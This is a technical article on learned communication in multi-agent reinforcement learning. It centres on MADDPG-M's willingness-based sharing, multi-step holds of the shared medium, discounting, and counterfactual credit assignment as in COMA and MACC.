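Besides reliability, willingness has to reflect how useful an agent's observation is to the others. In one of Kim and colleagues' tasks, two agents must each reach a destination, but each observes only the other's situation. Agent 2 started farther from its destination and needed more guidance, so agent 1 learned to broadcast in 18 of the 25 steps shown. In another task, four agents hunted prey, and the one with a wider view broadcast in 14 of 25 steps, with an average weight of 0.74 compared with about 0.26 for the others. The agents learned both patterns from the task reward.

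### Training through a hard choice

Neural networks learn using gradients, and selecting the observation of the agent with the highest number doesn't provide a useful one. If the agents' numbers are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, raising the second to 0.6 has no effect on which observation is shared, but raising it to 0.71 replaces the first agent's observation with the second's.

MADDPG-M avoids differentiating the maximum by using a critic. The communication critic $Q_i^\nu$ takes everyone's observations and willingness as inputs and predicts the task reward that will follow. A later section explains how it learns to do so. The communication policy then follows the gradient

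$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\, \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \nu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{c_i} Q_i^\nu(o_1, c_1, \ldots, o_N, c_N)\big|_{c_i = \nu_i(o_i)} \,\right].$$

This formula omits the medium because the communication policy treats it as part of the environment. Kim and colleagues train their weights the same way, and they say they train them separately from the rest of the agent because the selection rule isn't differentiable.

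However, the problem returns inside the critic. Kilinc and Montana do not analyse this, so what follows is an inference from their formulas. In broadcasting, let $b$ be the highest willingness among agent $i$'s teammates. If everything else stays fixed, the true expected return is

$$Q(c_i) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{other}} & \text{if } c_i < b, \\ R_i & \text{if } c_i > b, \end{cases}$$

where $R_i$ is the expected return when the medium holds agent $i$'s observation and $R_{\text{other}}$ the expected return when it holds the most willing teammate's. This is a step function, with a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump. A perfect critic would therefore give the policy no direction to follow.

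Training can still work because the agents explore and the critic is imperfect. Kilinc and Montana add random noise to the communication actions during training, so the replay buffer contains examples from both sides of the step. The critic is a neural network and tends to smooth the step into a ramp. Suppose that sharing agent $i$'s observation would raise the return by 4 and that the ramp is 0.1 wide, so its slope is 40. If $b$ varies evenly between 0.4 and 0.8 across the buffer and agent $i$'s willingness is 0.55, agent $i$ is on the ramp in a quarter of the samples. The average slope is therefore 10, which pushes agent $i$'s willingness up.

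If the ramp were half as wide, it would be twice as steep but agent $i$ would be on it half as often, so the average would still be 10. With a perfect step, the average would be zero however much noise there was. Exploration is therefore not enough without a smooth critic, and may not be enough even with one. If agent $i$'s willingness were 0.1, the agent would never be on the ramp and would get no push, even if its observation were the best one.

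Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, documented this kind of failure in a seemingly trivial task, where an agent on a line gets a reward for moving even slightly to the left of its starting point. DDPG failed in 6% of runs with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which Kilinc and Montana use, and in about 1% with another type of noise. In the failures with the other noise, the policy had drifted towards always moving right, where the critic was flat, and it stayed stuck even when Matheron and colleagues switched to collecting experience with the optimal policy. The policy drifted right in about half of all runs but usually recovered, which they attribute to the critic's smoothness. Rewards are rare in their task, whereas the landmark tasks give a reward at every step. But the return still jumps as willingness changes, so a communication policy could get stuck in a similar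 way, with its willingness too low for the medium ever to select its observation.

### Continuous or discrete communication actions

The communication actions could also be discrete, since the result is a choice between a few options. Training then needs a substitute for the missing slope, commonly the Gumbel-Softmax estimator. The policy gives each option a score, adds random noise and converts the results into weights that sum to 1. A "temperature" controls how evenly the weight is spread. Without the noise, scores of 1 and 0 become weights of 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, and about 0.99 and 0.01 at 0.2. In the "straight-through" version, the agent takes the option with the highest weight, but training uses the slope of the weights. This slope is biased because the agent used a single option rather than a weighted mixture. Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but can make the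 slopes extreme.

Kilinc and Montana tried discrete communication actions with this estimator and obtained an average reward of −44.54, compared with −43.91 for continuous ones. The difference is much smaller than the standard deviation of 7.75 reported for the continuous version. They kept the continuous actions because these seemed easier to generalise and extend.

*Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG* (Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) tested four alternatives to the Gumbel-Softmax estimator in nine grid-world tasks, and the best raised returns by up to 55%. The agents used discrete actions to act in the environment, so the gain may not carry over to sharing decisions. Still, with one of these estimators, a discrete version of MADDPG-M might do better than it did in 2018.

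## Deciding what to share less often than acting

During training, MADDPG-M's agents choose what to share less often than they move, which makes the effects of the two decisions easier to tell apart. This is a form of temporal abstraction, which treats a course of action lasting several steps as a single choice.

### Choices that last several steps

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the example of a traveller who decides whether to visit a distant city, then whether to fly or drive, and later how to move each muscle while phoning for a taxi. The standard single-agent model, the Markov decision process (MDP), cannot represent the larger decisions as single actions because every action lasts one step. The paper therefore adds "options" to the model. An option consists of the states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition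 for ending it. For example, the agent can start the option of opening a door when a door is nearby, and the option ends when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that ends after one step.

An option can also time out after a fixed number of steps. Such options are only "semi-Markov", because whether they end depends on how long they have been running as well as on the current state. Sutton and colleagues prove that if an agent chooses from a fixed set of options in an MDP and always lets them finish, its choices form a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP). Each choice in an SMDP has an expected discounted reward and probabilities for where the agent ends up and how many steps it takes to get there.

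The agent can learn the values of its options in much the same way as the values of single actions. If it starts option $o$ in state $s$, and the option ends $k$ steps later in state $s'$, the target for $Q(s,o)$ is

$$y = r^t + \gamma r^{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r^{t+k-1} + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s', o').$$

Rewards inside the option are discounted step by step, as if the agent had chosen each action separately. The value of what follows is multiplied by $\gamma^k$ because it begins $k$ steps later.

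Sutton and colleagues showed the benefits and drawbacks of multi-step options in a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. The agent could move one cell at a time, with a one-in-three chance of going in the wrong direction, or use options that took it to one of the room's two exits. When the goal was in a hallway, two rounds of planning with these options produced an optimal policy for every cell, while two rounds with single moves left most cells at their initial value of zero. When the goal was in the middle of a room, however, an agent that had only the hallway options did worse in the long run than agents that could make single moves, because it could reach the goal only by chance. Options can thus speed up learning, but an agent that has no other choices may be unable to learn the best policy.

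A sharing decision in MADDPG-M can be described as an option that ends after $C$ steps. The agents fill the medium, follow their action policies for those $C$ steps, and then decide again. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it assumes a fixed set of options and an agent that perceives the full state. MADDPG-M's action policies keep changing during training, so the same sharing decision can lead to different movements and rewards at different points in training. The SMDP is still a useful comparison, especially for how the communication policy discounts rewards.

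### Two taxis that can ask each other's plans

COM-Cooperative HRL, from 2004, was an early system that made separate decisions about communicating and acting. "HRL" stands for hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a task is a hierarchy of subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each. In *Learning to Communicate and Act using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan tested the system on two taxis in a five-by-five grid. Each passenger appears at one of four stations and wants to go to another. The taxis should make as many deliveries as possible and keep passengers' waiting times short.

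The designers specify the hierarchy in advance. At the top level, a taxi chooses among six subtasks: fetching a passenger from the blue, green, red or yellow station, delivering the passenger it has, and waiting. Fetching consists of navigating to a station and picking up the passenger, and navigating consists of moving one step at a time north, south, east or west. The value of choosing a subtask is the value of the subtask plus the value of completing the rest of the job.

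This structure reduces how much the taxis have to learn. A single table covering both taxis' situations and all the basic actions would have 2.56 billion entries, whereas the two taxis in COM-Cooperative HRL have 1,869,230 values to learn between them. Much of the reduction comes from ignoring whatever is irrelevant to the current subtask. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan, 2004) gives the example of a trash-collecting robot, which can ignore whether the trash cans are full while it is driving to the dump.

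The taxis coordinate only when choosing a top-level subtask. Before each such choice, a taxi decides whether to find out what the other taxi is doing. If it communicates, it chooses using learned subtask values that take the other taxi's current subtask into account. For example, going to the blue station may have a high value when the other taxi is on its way to the red station but a low one when the other is also going to blue. If it doesn't communicate, it uses a separate set of learned values that ignores the other taxi's subtask.

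With $\kappa$ for the cost of communicating, the taxi communicates when

$$Q(\text{root}, s, \text{communicate}) - \kappa > Q(\text{root}, s, \text{do not communicate}),$$

where "root" is the top level of the hierarchy. (Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan add the cost instead of subtracting it, so it has to be a negative number for the comparison to make sense.) If a taxi expects a return of 12 with communication and 10 without it, it will communicate at any cost below 2. This is the same kind of comparison as Pynadath and Tambe's criterion for sending a message, except that the taxis learn both values from experience instead of calculating them from a model.

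Subtasks take different amounts of time, so when one taxi finishes, the other is usually still busy. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan let the busy taxi continue while the other chooses its next subtask. Making the busy taxi abandon its subtask, or making the other wait, would require a central mechanism to synchronise them. MADDPG-M doesn't have this mismatch in timing because all its agents make their sharing decisions at the same time and hold them for the same number of steps.

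When communication was free, the taxis delivered more passengers, with shorter waits, than "selfish" taxis that never communicated. Selfish taxis sometimes went to the same station, and the second to arrive found nobody there unless another passenger had turned up. COM-Cooperative HRL eventually did as well as an earlier version in which the taxis always announced their subtasks, but it learned more slowly because it had 28% more values to learn.

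Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan then tried communication costs of 0, 1, 5 and 10, with a new passenger every five steps on average. As the cost rose, the number of deliveries and the average wait came closer to those of the selfish taxis. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan conclude that the taxis learned not to communicate when the cost was high. This is the natural interpretation, although their graphs show the taxis' performance and not how often they communicated.

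The taxis exchange the names of their subtasks, not their observations. This is enough to stop them from going to the same station and gives each taxi a rough idea of where the other is, but it wouldn't solve the landmark problem. If the gifted agent told a teammate that it was heading for the first landmark, the teammate would know which landmark to avoid but still have false positions for the other two. Also, a taxi that needs information decides whether to accept a reward penalty to get it, whereas in MADDPG-M the agents that have observations compete to share them.

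### Holding the medium for five steps

Kilinc and Montana base their two levels on a 2016 single-agent method by Kulkarni and colleagues, in which a top-level policy chooses a goal and a lower-level policy pursues it until the agent reaches it. In MADDPG-M, the contents of the medium serve as the goal, but they stay in place for a fixed time, whether or not the agents reach any landmarks.

At the start of a hold, the medium selects and stores observations according to the agents' willingness to share. For the next $C$ steps its contents don't change:

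$$m^t = m^{t+1} = \cdots = m^{t+C-1}.$$

The agents still receive new private observations at every step and choose their movements from these and the frozen medium. At the end of the hold, the program adds up each agent's task rewards to get the accumulated reward,

$$K_i = \sum_{j=0}^{C-1} r_i^{t+j},$$

and stores it with everyone's observations from the beginning and end of the hold and the willingness values. (The formula in Kilinc and Montana's paper includes one reward too many, but their pseudo-code adds up $C$ of them.) The agents then make a new sharing decision. With $C = 5$, the value in Kilinc and Montana's main experiments, an episode of 25 steps contains five sharing decisions.

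In their 2019 seminar slides, Kilinc and Montana describe the choice of $C$ as a trade-off. If $C$ is close to 1, it is unclear whether a reward was due to what the agents shared or to how they moved. If $C$ is close to the length of the episode, the medium becomes too outdated.

Longer holds also give the communication policies fewer examples to learn from. Over 100,000 training episodes, the action policies get 2.5 million steps of experience, but the communication policies get only 500,000 holds. Kilinc and Montana give the size of the replay buffer as one million transitions. If both buffers are this large, the action policies' buffer discards its oldest contents, while the communication policies' buffer never fills up. At the end of training, the communication critic would then still be learning from the first holds, when a good sharing decision could be followed by a low reward because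 the agents hadn't yet learned to move. The paper doesn't discuss this possible side effect.

Kilinc and Montana tested several values of $C$ in the broadcasting task where the gifted agent can change during an episode. Values above 2 improved training, but which of these values they used made little difference. This suggests that the results did not depend on choosing exactly five steps, at least for that task.

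### Why old observations do little harm

Kilinc and Montana also tried holding the agents' willingness values fixed while the medium kept updating. The same agent remained the sender for $C$ steps, but its teammates received its latest observation at every step. The agents learned a better policy when the medium was frozen as well, even though the shared information was then less current. Kilinc and Montana explain that an updating medium changes whenever the sender moves, so the receivers have to base their actions on something that keeps shifting.

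The geometry of the task helps explain why freezing the medium does so little harm. Suppose the sender is at position 2 on a line and observes a landmark 3 units to its right. A receiver can work out that the landmark is at position 5. If the sender then moves to position 4, its new observation puts the landmark 1 unit to its right, which again gives position 5. The old observation locates the landmark just as well as the new one because it contains both the sender's old position and the old distance. The live version would give the receiver the same information in numbers that change at every step, and the receiver's network would have to learn that the changes don't matter. Other parts of the frozen observation, such as the sender's velocity and its teammates' positions, do become outdated, but each receiver observes its teammates' positions directly.

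Freezing has another advantage when the gifted agent changes in the middle of an episode. An observation that was correct at the start of the hold remains correct, even if its sender is no longer gifted. With a live medium, the same sender would then pass on false positions until the next sharing decision. But if the agents choose a false observation at the start, a frozen medium keeps it for the whole hold.

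All of this depends on the landmarks staying still. If a landmark moved half a unit per step, an agent relying on a frozen observation would be aiming two units away from it by the last step of a five-step hold. In cooperative driving, much of what a car needs to know about is moving, so the length of the hold would probably matter more than it did in the test, and the live medium might do better than the frozen one.

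### Discounting across a hold

The communication critic learns to predict the reward for the current hold plus the discounted value of the holds that follow. By the SMDP formula, its target for a hold of $C$ steps would be

$$y_i = \sum_{j=0}^{C-1} \gamma^j r_i^{t+j} + \gamma^C Q_i^{\nu\prime}(o'', c''),$$

where $o''$ and $c''$ are all the agents' observations and communication actions at the start of the next hold, and $Q_i^{\nu\prime}$ is the target network. Kilinc and Montana use a simpler target:

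$$y_i = K_i + \gamma\, Q_i^{\nu\prime}(o'', c'').$$

It differs from the SMDP target in two ways. The rewards within a hold all count equally, and the discount factor applies once per hold instead of once per step. With $\gamma = 0.85$ and $C = 5$, this makes a large difference to how much later rewards count:

| Steps until the reward | Weight with the SMDP target | Weight with MADDPG-M's target |
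|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.52 |

Discounting by 0.85 every five steps has about the same long-run effect as discounting by $0.85^{1/5} \approx 0.968$ at every step. The communication policies therefore give much more weight to distant rewards than the action policies, which apply $\gamma = 0.85$ at every step. A reward 20 steps away keeps about half its value for a communication policy, but only about 4% for an action policy.

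This may be reasonable, because all holds have the same length and can therefore serve as the time steps of a slower decision process, with a discount factor of 0.85 per hold. The communication policies then maximise a different quantity from the discounted return $R_i$ that defines the game, but one closer to the total reward per episode, which Kilinc and Montana use to measure performance. The shortcut would be harder to justify if holds varied in length, because a one-step hold would then discount future reward as much as a ten-step hold. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan use learning rules based on the SMDP model for their taxis, whose subtasks vary in length.

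The simpler target makes the test of different hold lengths harder to interpret. Kilinc and Montana ran that test with $\gamma = 0.7$. A discount of 0.7 per hold is equivalent to about 0.84 per step for $C = 2$ and 0.93 per step for $C = 5$. Longer holds therefore also made the communication policies more far-sighted, and either change could have produced the improvement above $C = 2$. Repeating the test with the SMDP target would separate the two effects.

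### Deciding at every step after training

After training, Kilinc and Montana set $C$ to 1, so the agents make a new sharing decision at every step, or 25 decisions in a 25-step episode instead of five. The hold is therefore used only in training and doesn't save any communication when the agents are in use. All of their performance figures for trained agents come from this setting.

Changing the rules after training could cause problems, since the communication policies learned to choose observations that would stay in the medium for five steps. Sutton and colleagues give some reason to think the change is safe. In their framework, an agent that has learned the values of its options can abandon its current option at any step where switching has a higher value than continuing. They show that an agent that does this can perform better than one that always lets its options finish.

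MADDPG-M's agents don't check whether keeping the old observation would be better than replacing it. They compute new willingness values and share the observation with the highest one. The task is the main reason this does little harm. While the landmarks stay still, two correct observations of them lead to the same positions, so replacing one with the other does no harm. The action policies have also received a fresh medium before, in the first step of every hold. Deciding more often lets agents correct a wrong choice after one step instead of five.

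The action policies learn as if the medium never changed, an assumption that no longer holds. Their critics' targets combine the agent's next private observation with the same shared observation. This makes little difference if the agents consistently share correct observations, but it could matter if they keep switching between correct and false ones. Kilinc and Montana don't report how the trained agents perform with $C = 5$, so it is unclear how much the change helps.

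### Later systems with slower and faster decisions

Liang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-robot Cooperation in Partially Observable Environment*, developed a method with a very similar two-level structure. They call it COM-cooperative HRL, almost the same name as the taxi system's. At the upper level, a "partner selector" learns a communication strategy from the rewards that the robots earn over a short period of the task, much as MADDPG-M uses short-term task rewards. At the lower level, a controller chooses each robot's actions from its own observation and the shared information. Liang and colleagues wanted to avoid broadcasting because it uses communication inefficiently and can give robots redundant information that interferes with learning. They report that their robots learned faster and performed better than with the alternatives they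 tested.

*Distributed and hierarchical deep reinforcement learning for multi-robot autonomous cooperation* (Liang, 2024) explains that such hierarchies have wider appeal because robots can learn to cooperate by choosing from a small set of high-level actions, which makes controlling each robot an ordinary single-agent problem. The taxis similarly coordinated their choice of stations but not their individual moves.

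*Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Alippi and Cini, 2025) presents hierarchical message-passing policies (HiMPo), in which the slower levels set goals for the levels below them instead of deciding what to share. The agents that act in the environment are called "workers", and above them are one or two levels of managers that exist only as policies. In one experiment, robots explore a grid divided into four quadrants, each with its own sub-manager. A top-level manager sends each sub-manager a goal every ten steps, the sub-managers send goals to the robots in their quadrants every five steps, and the robots choose an action at every step. A goal is a list of numbers whose meaning the policies learn during training.

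Workers also exchange learned messages with their neighbours at every step, but no level of HiMPo decides whether to share an observation. A graph determines whose messages each agent receives, and in these experiments it connects agents within observation range of each other. Unlike MADDPG-M, which applies temporal abstraction to communication, HiMPo therefore applies it to planning.

The two methods reward their slower decisions similarly. The top-level manager's reward for a goal is the undiscounted sum of the task rewards that the workers under it earn while the goal is in force, averaged over those workers. The discount factor again applies once per goal. Marzi and colleagues define the overall objective with the same discounting, so the manager's objective matches it exactly. Their proof that the lower levels' objectives also agree with it requires discount factors close to 1 and goals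 that don't last too long. They use a factor of 0.99, which for a five-step goal is equivalent to 0.998 per step. Kilinc and Montana use a much lower factor, 0.85, and offer no comparable proof for MADDPG-M.

HiMPo rewards each worker according to how much better its goal turned out than its manager's critic had predicted, rather than giving it the task reward directly. Marzi and colleagues tested this in a foraging game in which ten agents can either eat food for an immediate individual reward or deliver it to a landmark, which earns nothing immediately but makes the episode longer for everyone. On the largest map, HiMPo's average return was 1,168, compared with 381 when workers also received the task reward and 375 when they received only the task reward. On the smallest map, adding the task reward raised the average from 1,467 to 1,682, though the results varied considerably between runs.

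Marzi and colleagues also tried goals lasting 2, 5 and 15 steps in the foraging game. Goal length made little difference on average, much as in Kilinc and Montana's test. Shorter goals could improve performance on easier maps but hurt it on the largest, where agents need more steps to find and deliver food. The best interval between high-level decisions therefore seems to depend on how long their effects take to appear.

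## Working out whether sharing caused the reward

Holding the medium for several steps gives a sharing decision time to affect the reward. But the reward also depends on how the agents move, where earlier decisions left them and how much they have learned. Suppose agent 2 is gifted and the team of three earns a low reward over one hold. To learn correctly from this, the algorithm has to determine whose decision was at fault, whether that decision was about sharing or movement, when the damage happened, and whether the receivers could yet use what they received.

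### Four explanations for a low reward

The agent with the highest willingness value may be the wrong one to share its observation. If the agents' values are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the medium holds agent 1's false landmark positions. The team would have done better if agent 1 had output 0.5 or if agent 2 had output 0.8, so either agent could be responsible for the low reward. Agent 3's value made no difference, but agent 3 receives the same low reward. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) explain in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that a gradient based on a shared reward does not isolate one agent's contribution, and that it becomes very noisy when many teammates are exploring at once. IC3Net, another method for learning to communicate, reduces this problem by giving agents individual rewards.

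Alternatively, agent 2 may have filled the medium with true positions, but agents 1 and 3 both headed for the same landmark and collided. The low reward then pushes agent 2 to share less, even though the collision was caused by how the other two moved. Conversely, an agent following false positions can reach a true landmark by chance, and the reward then reinforces a bad broadcast.

Timing makes this harder because the agents' positions carry over from one hold to the next. A good broadcast might bring the agents to their landmarks in the first five steps, and a false one might then replace it. The rewards at steps six and seven will still be high because the agents have barely moved away, so the false broadcast gets some of the credit for rewards that the good one produced.

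Finally, the receivers may not have learned to use shared observations. Early in training, their networks respond to the medium more or less arbitrarily, so true positions earn no more than false ones. Comparing the two at that stage doesn't measure how valuable the true positions would be to a trained receiver. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish "positive signaling", where messages relate to what the sender observes or does, from "positive listening", where messages change what the receiver does. They trained pairs of agents on small matrix games and found a case of signaling without listening, in which the messages carried information about the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent.

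Lowe and colleagues propose detecting listening by changing the message while keeping the receiver's observation fixed, and measuring how much the receiver's choice of action changes. A correlation between messages and actions can miss listening. For example, the same message might make a receiver go left in half of situations and right in the other half, which averages out to no correlation.

### The argument for accumulated reward

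Kilinc and Montana train the communication policies on the accumulated reward $K_i$, the sum of agent $i$'s task rewards over a hold. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. The environment never rewards sharing itself, only performance on the task.
2. Sharing affects performance only through the receivers' actions, because the environment responds to the agents' movements and not to the contents of the medium.
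3. The receivers use the same shared observation throughout the hold, so its effect is spread over $C$ steps. The natural measure of a sharing decision is therefore the reward for all of those steps.
4. The contents of the medium depend on every agent's willingness, so predicting $K_i$ requires information about the whole team.

The communication critic $Q_i^\nu$ therefore takes all the agents' observations and communication actions as inputs. It learns by minimising the loss

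$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q_i^\nu(o_1, c_1, \ldots, o_N, c_N) - y_i\right)^2\right],$$

where $y_i$ is the target from the previous section, $K_i$ plus the discounted value of later holds. The value of later holds matters because the third premise is incomplete: a good broadcast leaves the agents closer to the landmarks, which also raises their rewards in later holds.

The communication policy then follows the gradient given earlier, which depends on the critic's slope with respect to $c_i$. For each hold in the training batch, the algorithm keeps the other agents' recorded willingness values and recomputes only agent $i$'s. The slope $\nabla_{c_i} Q_i^\nu$ estimates how the reward would have changed if agent $i$ had been slightly more willing to share and the other agents' sharing decisions had stayed the same.

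In principle, this deals with two of the four difficulties fairly well. The critic can separate the agents' contributions by comparing holds in which their willingness differed. It can also allow for where the agents were at the start of a hold, because their observations include their positions. But its inputs don't include the agents' movements or any description of their action policies. If an agent shared the right observation but a collision followed, the critic can only average that hold with others in which the receivers moved sensibly. And as the receivers learn, the same sharing decision leads to a higher $K_i$, so the critic's target keeps shifting.

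### When does adding up rewards help?

A sum of five rewards may be a better signal than one reward, but longer holds also leave fewer decisions to learn from. A simple calculation with invented quantities illustrates the trade-off. It leaves out bootstrapping, the critic's use of its own predictions of later rewards, so each decision gets credit only for the rewards during its hold.

Suppose that sharing the right observation instead of a wrong one adds a constant $d$ to the reward at every step, and that everything else adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ per step. Over a hold, the effect adds up to $Cd$ and the variance of the noise to $C\sigma^2$. A common measure of the information in one decision is the squared effect divided by the variance, which is $Cd^2/\sigma^2$. An episode of $T$ steps contains $T/C$ decisions, so the total information is

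$$\frac{T}{C} \times \frac{(Cd)^2}{C\sigma^2} = \frac{T d^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The hold length $C$ doesn't change the total information from the decisions. With $C = 5$, each decision is five times as informative as with $C = 1$, but there are only a fifth as many.

Now suppose that the effect grows during the hold, adding $d$ at the first step, $2d$ at the second and so on up to $Cd$. The total effect is $C(C+1)d/2$, and the information per episode becomes

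$$\frac{T}{C} \times \frac{\left(C(C+1)d/2\right)^2}{C\sigma^2} = \frac{T d^2}{\sigma^2} \times \frac{(C+1)^2}{4}.$$

This is 2.25 times as much as with one-step holds when $C = 2$, and 9 times as much when $C = 5$. The landmark task has this kind of growing effect while the agents are travelling. An agent that heads for a true landmark gets closer with every step, so its advantage over an agent heading elsewhere grows until it arrives.

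The assumption of independent noise is less realistic, because random movements also carry over. If each step adds a random displacement that affects all later rewards in the hold, the variance of the summed noise for $C = 5$ is $55\sigma^2$ instead of $5\sigma^2$. The squared effect is $225d^2$, so each episode would provide $225/(55 \times 5) \approx 0.82$ times as much information as with one-step holds, and accumulation would be slightly harmful.

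Adding up rewards therefore helps when the effect of sharing builds up faster than the noise. The landmark task probably lies between the last two cases, because the agents' exploratory movements persist but a collision penalty, for example, lasts only as long as the contact. A bootstrapping critic can also learn about delayed effects with $C = 1$, although it depends more on its own early, inaccurate predictions. So the improvement that Kilinc and Montana found for $C$ above 2 can't be attributed to accumulation alone, especially since longer holds also give the receivers a steadier medium to learn from.

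### Comparing with what didn't happen

A more basic objection is that $K_i$ records only what happened. Suppose agent 2 shares its observation and the team earns −9 over the hold. Sharing agent 2's observation helped if sharing agent 1's would have led to −14, but it made no difference if that would also have led to −9. The communication critic could in principle predict the alternative outcome from the same inputs with agent 2's willingness lowered, but the policy gradient uses only the critic's slope at the current willingness. In broadcasting, as explained earlier, the true slope is zero except where one agent's willingness overtakes another's.

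Researchers had a way of making the comparison explicit for ordinary actions. A "difference reward" is the team's reward minus the reward it would have received if one agent had taken some default action instead. Computing it usually means running the simulation again for every agent, and someone has to choose the default. Foerster and colleagues avoided both in a method called counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA). A centralised critic estimates $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$, the value of the whole team's actions, and agent $i$ learns from the advantage

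$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (a'_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})).$$

Here $\pi_i(a'_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $a'_i$ given its history, and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions, which stay fixed. The subtracted sum is called the "counterfactual baseline". Suppose an agent shares with probability 0.6, and the critic's estimates are 10 for sharing and 6 for withholding. The baseline is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 6 = 8.4$, so the advantage is 1.6 for sharing and −2.4 for withholding.

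The baseline does not bias the gradient because, as Amato notes, it doesn't depend on the action the agent took. It reduces the noise and removes what the other agents would have contributed anyway. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit could observe only its surroundings. In four scenarios, COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of battles. A version that subtracted the estimated value of the state instead of the counterfactual baseline won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in every scenario except the third, though COMA won more often in all four.

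However, adding such a baseline to MADDPG-M would have no effect. COMA's policies are stochastic, and their gradient multiplies the probability of an action by its advantage, so the size of the advantage matters. MADDPG-M's gradient uses only the derivative of the critic with respect to $c_i$, and a baseline that doesn't depend on $c_i$ has a derivative of zero. MADDPG-M lacks a direct comparison between sharing and withholding, and a way to account for how the receivers would respond.

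### Calculating a message's value through its receivers

Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2020) provide both in *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning*. Their method, multi-agent counterfactual communication (MACC), applies COMA's comparison to messages. Each agent has separate policies for acting and communicating, and sends short binary messages that arrive one step later. All agents receive the same team reward.

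The centralised critic learns only the value of joint actions, $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$. Vanneste and colleagues don't train a critic to predict the value of messages from reward, because that value changes whenever the receivers' policies change. They calculate it instead. If $\mathbf{z}$ contains everyone's messages and $M_j(\mathbf{z})$ is the part that reaches agent $j$, the value of the messages is

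$$Q_{\text{msg}}(\mathbf{z}) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} Q(s', \mathbf{a}) \prod_j \pi_j(a_j \mid o'_j, M_j(\mathbf{z})),$$

where $s'$ and $o'_j$ are the state and observations when the messages arrive. In other words, MACC works out how likely each joint action would be after these messages, and averages the values of those actions. The sender's advantage is this value minus the average over the messages it might have sent, with the other agents' messages fixed:

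$$A_i(\mathbf{z}) = Q_{\text{msg}}(\mathbf{z}) - \sum_{z'_i} \nu_i(z'_i)\, Q_{\text{msg}}(z'_i, \mathbf{z}_{-i}).$$

$\nu_i(z'_i)$ is the probability that agent $i$'s communication policy picks message $z'_i$, given its observation and the messages it has received.

In an invented example, the critic assigns a value of 10 to the receiver going left and 4 to it going right. The receiver goes left 80% of the time after message 1 and 30% of the time after message 0. Message 1 therefore has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 4 = 8.8$, and message 0 has one of $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 4 = 5.8$. If the sender picks each message half the time, its baseline is 7.3, and message 1 has an advantage of $8.8 - 7.3 = 1.5$.

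If the receiver happens to go right after message 1 and gets a bad result, this does not count against the sender, because the calculation uses the receiver's probabilities and not the action it took. This largely separates errors in communicating from errors in acting. Using probabilities also means that if the receiver learns to go left 95% of the time after message 1, the message's calculated value rises to 9.7 at once, without the critic having to relearn it from new rewards.

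If the receiver ignores messages, both have the same value and the sender learns nothing. That is correct, but it leaves the agents in the deadlock described earlier, where the sender has no reason to send useful messages because the receiver has no reason to follow them. Vanneste and colleagues therefore add an optional "social loss". For each bit of a message, it compares the receiver's action probabilities with what they would be if that bit were flipped, and encourages the receiver to make them different. This gives the sender a signal to learn from, but it may also make the receiver respond to useless messages.

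Messages can also affect later messages, for example when one agent passes information on to another. MACC estimates this part of their value by working backwards from the end of the episode and adds it, discounted, to the formula above.

### What MACC gained and what it cost

Vanneste and colleagues compared MACC with COMA and MADDPG on four navigation tasks. In the simplest, a speaker tells a listener which landmark to go to. In "simple reference", each of two agents knows the other's target. A third task has one speaker and three listeners, and in the last a broker has to relay the speaker's messages. Rewards closer to zero are better:

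| Task | MACC, exact | MACC without social loss | COMA | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener | −14.10 | −13.95 | −28.17 | −25.19 |
| Simple reference | −14.56 | −14.39 | −56.03 | −37.80 |
| One speaker, three listeners | −14.01 | −21.18 | −30.51 | −37.62 |
| Speaker, broker and listener | −23.94 | −33.74 | −33.79 | −34.21 |

MACC did much better than COMA and MADDPG on every task, and the social loss mattered most on the two tasks with more agents. Without that loss, MACC did no better than COMA on the task with a broker. In the speaker–listener task, COMA and MADDPG learned basic communication sooner than MACC, because they learned messages directly from the critic, while MACC could learn them only once the listener started responding. Vanneste and colleagues trained each method five times and dropped the best and worst runs, so the averages are less certain than they look.

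The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it goes through every joint action. With five possible actions each, three receivers have 125 joint actions, and ten have almost ten million. A faster version draws random joint actions from the receivers' policies. Another, agent-based sampling, goes through all of one receiver's actions while sampling the others', and repeats this for each receiver. The number of critic evaluations per message therefore grows linearly with the number of receivers, reaching about 50 for ten receivers.

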